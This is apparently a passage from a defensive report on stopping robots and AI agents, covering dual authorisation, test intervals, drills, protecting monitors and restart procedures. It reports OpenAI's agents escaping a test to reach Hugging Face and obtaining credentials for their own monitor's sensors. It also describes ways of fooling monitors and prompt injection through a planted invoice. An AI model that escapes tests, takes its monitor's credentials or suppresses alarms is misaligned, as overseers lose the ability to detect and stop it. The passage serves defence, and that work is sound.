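**Approval by two parties.** The system sends the stop only after a second authorised person agrees. A thief then needs two accounts, and one angry employee can't act alone. But if the second person takes eight minutes to wake up and read the alarm, the robots stop eight minutes later. An AI agent that takes ten actions a minute would take 80 more in that time. NIST's general catalogue of security controls calls this dual authorization and advises organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

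The system can limit how many machines each command stops. If one command can stop at most 20 robots, and the system accepts one command a minute, a fleet of 400 takes 19 minutes to stop. This delay helps most when the danger comes from many machines stopping at once. Three gigawatts of home inverters, at 5 kilowatts each, is 600,000 inverters. An intruder limited to 1,000 a minute would need ten hours to switch them all off, which gives the grid operator a chance to notice. But the limit has to be stored where the intruder can't change it, and a manufacturer that urgently needed to shut down 600,000 faulty inverters would also need ten hours.

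**Separate credentials.** Stopping robots and sending them on deliveries should require different accounts, so that someone who steals the everyday password can't stop the fleet or cancel a stop. Logging in to a second account might delay the engineer by a minute, or by far longer if the only key is in a locked office. At Subaru, one account could look up customers, add users and send commands, and Curry writes that such systems rely on trust because employees need broad access to do their normal work.

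A **local override** is a switch on the robot that lets someone beside it cancel a remote stop or cut the robot off from remote commands. It doesn't slow the remote stop, but someone has to travel to the robot to use it. A thief beside the robot could also use it to cancel or block the stop. Requiring a lock or a second key reduces that risk but makes the override slightly slower to use.

**A record of every use.** A log that the sender of a stop command can't alter shows afterwards who stopped which machine, and a message to the owner lets them object at once. Writing the entry takes milliseconds, but the designer has to decide whether a stop should wait if the log is unavailable, in which case it may never happen, or go ahead and possibly leave no record.

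Ruter chose to control the connection instead. The Yutong bus has only one external connection, so the operator can isolate it easily. Ruter can also hold back incoming updates long enough to inspect them, and it is developing firewalls to keep control local. Holding back updates delays urgent security fixes as well as malicious updates. Isolating the bus completely would also cut off remote diagnostics.

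Britain does not update its Yutong buses remotely. The transport secretary told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that staff install the updates in a workshop, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). England has about 600 of these buses. If its garages could update a total of 20 a day, a fix would take 30 working days to reach them all.

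### How often to test a stop

A stop can break without anybody noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Suppose a relay is supposed to cut the power to a warehouse cart, and its contacts weld together. The cart runs normally until somebody tries to stop it. Engineers therefore test such devices at regular intervals and estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the device won't work when somebody needs it:

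average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T is the time between tests. The chance that the relay fails during one interval is roughly λ × T. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so a relay that fails stays broken for half the interval on average, which is why the formula divides by two.

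With one such failure per million hours and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.0044. About one attempted stop in 228 would fail. More frequent tests improve this in proportion:

| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | Stops that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 0.0044 | 1 in 228 |
| One month (730 hours) | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,740 |
| One week (168 hours) | 0.000084 | 1 in 11,900 |

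These figures assume that a test takes no time and finds every fault. If a weekly test disables the relay for an hour while the cart keeps running, the cart is unprotected 0.6% of the time, which is worse than the 0.44% from testing once a year. The cart should therefore stand still during the test.

A proper test has to make the cart stop, because an incomplete one leaves some faults in place for years. Suppose the yearly test checks that the relay receives the signal but not that its contacts open, and so misses one dangerous fault in ten. Over a ten-year life, the missed faults add another 0.0044 to the risk, which about doubles it.

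### Why the formula doesn't cover attacks or AI agents

The formula assumes that failures happen at random, regardless of when the stop is needed, but an intruder can choose when to disable it. If the intruder disables the relay at 02:00 and takes over the cart at 02:05, the chance that the stop fails is close to 100%, even if it passed a test at midnight. The Triton intruders targeted the safety controllers themselves. Attacks also violate the assumption that devices fail independently. Two relays from different batches rarely weld shut on the same night, but an attacker can exploit one software flaw to disable every copy of a stop at once.

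The hardware may be the easier part of stopping an AI agent, because a relay either opens or stays shut. When the stop arrives, an agent might be waiting for a reply, running three sub-agents or using a token it found in a file. A stop that works in the first situation may miss something in the others, and a new model or tool can create situations that no earlier test included. If 30 trial stops all succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to situations like those in the trials.

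Testers therefore also need to look for failures. NIST and its partner agencies recommend that organisations have both people and AI systems attack their control measures before relying on them. They advise using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. That condition is sensible, given that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping from a test.

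### Drills

A technical test shows that the stop command works, but not whether the engineer on duty can find the right account at 02:25, knows which agents are running or feels free to interrupt them. The October guidance recommends drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. It also recommends that organisations define indicators and severity levels for incidents in advance, so that the person on duty doesn't have to invent them.

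A useful drill would run at night on a copy of the invoice agent connected to a fake bank. Someone would plant a harmless instruction, and the company would time detection and containment separately. It should time containment until the last fake payment, not until the engineer presses a button, because a revoked token can keep working.

Drills should also cover contact with outsiders, as the unread email at Services Australia and the dispatchers on hold with Waymo suggest. Calling the bank during a drill would let the company discover a number that no longer works before an emergency. Announced drills during office hours will make the company's response look faster than it would be at night.

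### Protecting the monitors

A hijacker who can silence the monitor may not need to defeat the stop, because nobody will know to use it. The risk is real, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for their own monitor's sensors in July.

The monitor must share no accounts or passwords with the agent and should preferably run on separate machines. The owner also has to treat silence from the monitor as a warning. A heartbeat can reveal that the monitor has crashed, but an intruder can keep the heartbeat going while blocking the alarms. A harmless test event also checks whether the monitor can detect a problem and deliver a warning. For example, the owner could send the monitor a fake suspicious payment every hour and have a separate system raise an alarm if no warning arrives. The owner would then normally learn about a broken monitor within an hour. The test events should look like real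 payments, because an intruder who recognised them could let their warnings through and suppress all others.

People can disable a monitor as well, often for ordinary reasons such as too many false alarms. If changing a threshold or muting an alert takes a second person's approval, an intruder with one stolen account can't do it quietly. The delay does little harm, because muting an alarm is seldom urgent.

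### Before the agent runs again

Once the agent has stopped, its owner faces pressure to restart it as invoices pile up and carts block the aisles. Restarting too early can undo the response. The Saudi plant restarted its controller with the intruders still at large, and OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

For the invoice agent, a careful restart would follow this order:

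1. *Find the route in.* If a planted instruction in an invoice caused the payments, the engineer removes that invoice from the queue and looks for others like it. Otherwise a clean copy of the agent will read the same text and do the same thing.
2. *Replace the credentials.* This includes passwords and tokens that the agent could read, as well as its own. It comes after closing the route, because an intruder who still has access can steal the new ones too.
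3. *Restore a known-good copy.* The copy must date from before the intrusion, not merely from before the first strange payment. In the Drift case, the intrusion began months before the thefts, so a copy from the previous month might not have been safe.
4. *Check stored memory.* A false note about a supplier's bank details can survive a complete reinstallation if the agent's memory is in a separate database. The engineer can delete everything the agent saved after the takeover, or compare each note with an independent record.
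5. *Attest again.* A fresh report confirms that the approved software is running. It doesn't show that the memory or the invoices are clean, so it can't replace the earlier steps.
6. *Resume with narrower permissions.* The agent might at first only match invoices with orders, then pay existing suppliers up to £500, while a person releases everything else.

If investigators can't find how the attacker got in, the owner must choose between a longer stop and a restart that may repeat the incident. Narrow permissions then matter more, since they limit the damage from whatever the investigators missed. Restarting is also a good time to require two approvals, because the agent does no harm while it waits and the only loss is the work it would have done.

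Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that organisations used to finish responding and recovering within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. An owner who can stop an agent quickly therefore also needs another way to do its work during recovery, such as a clerk who still knows how to pay the invoices by hand.
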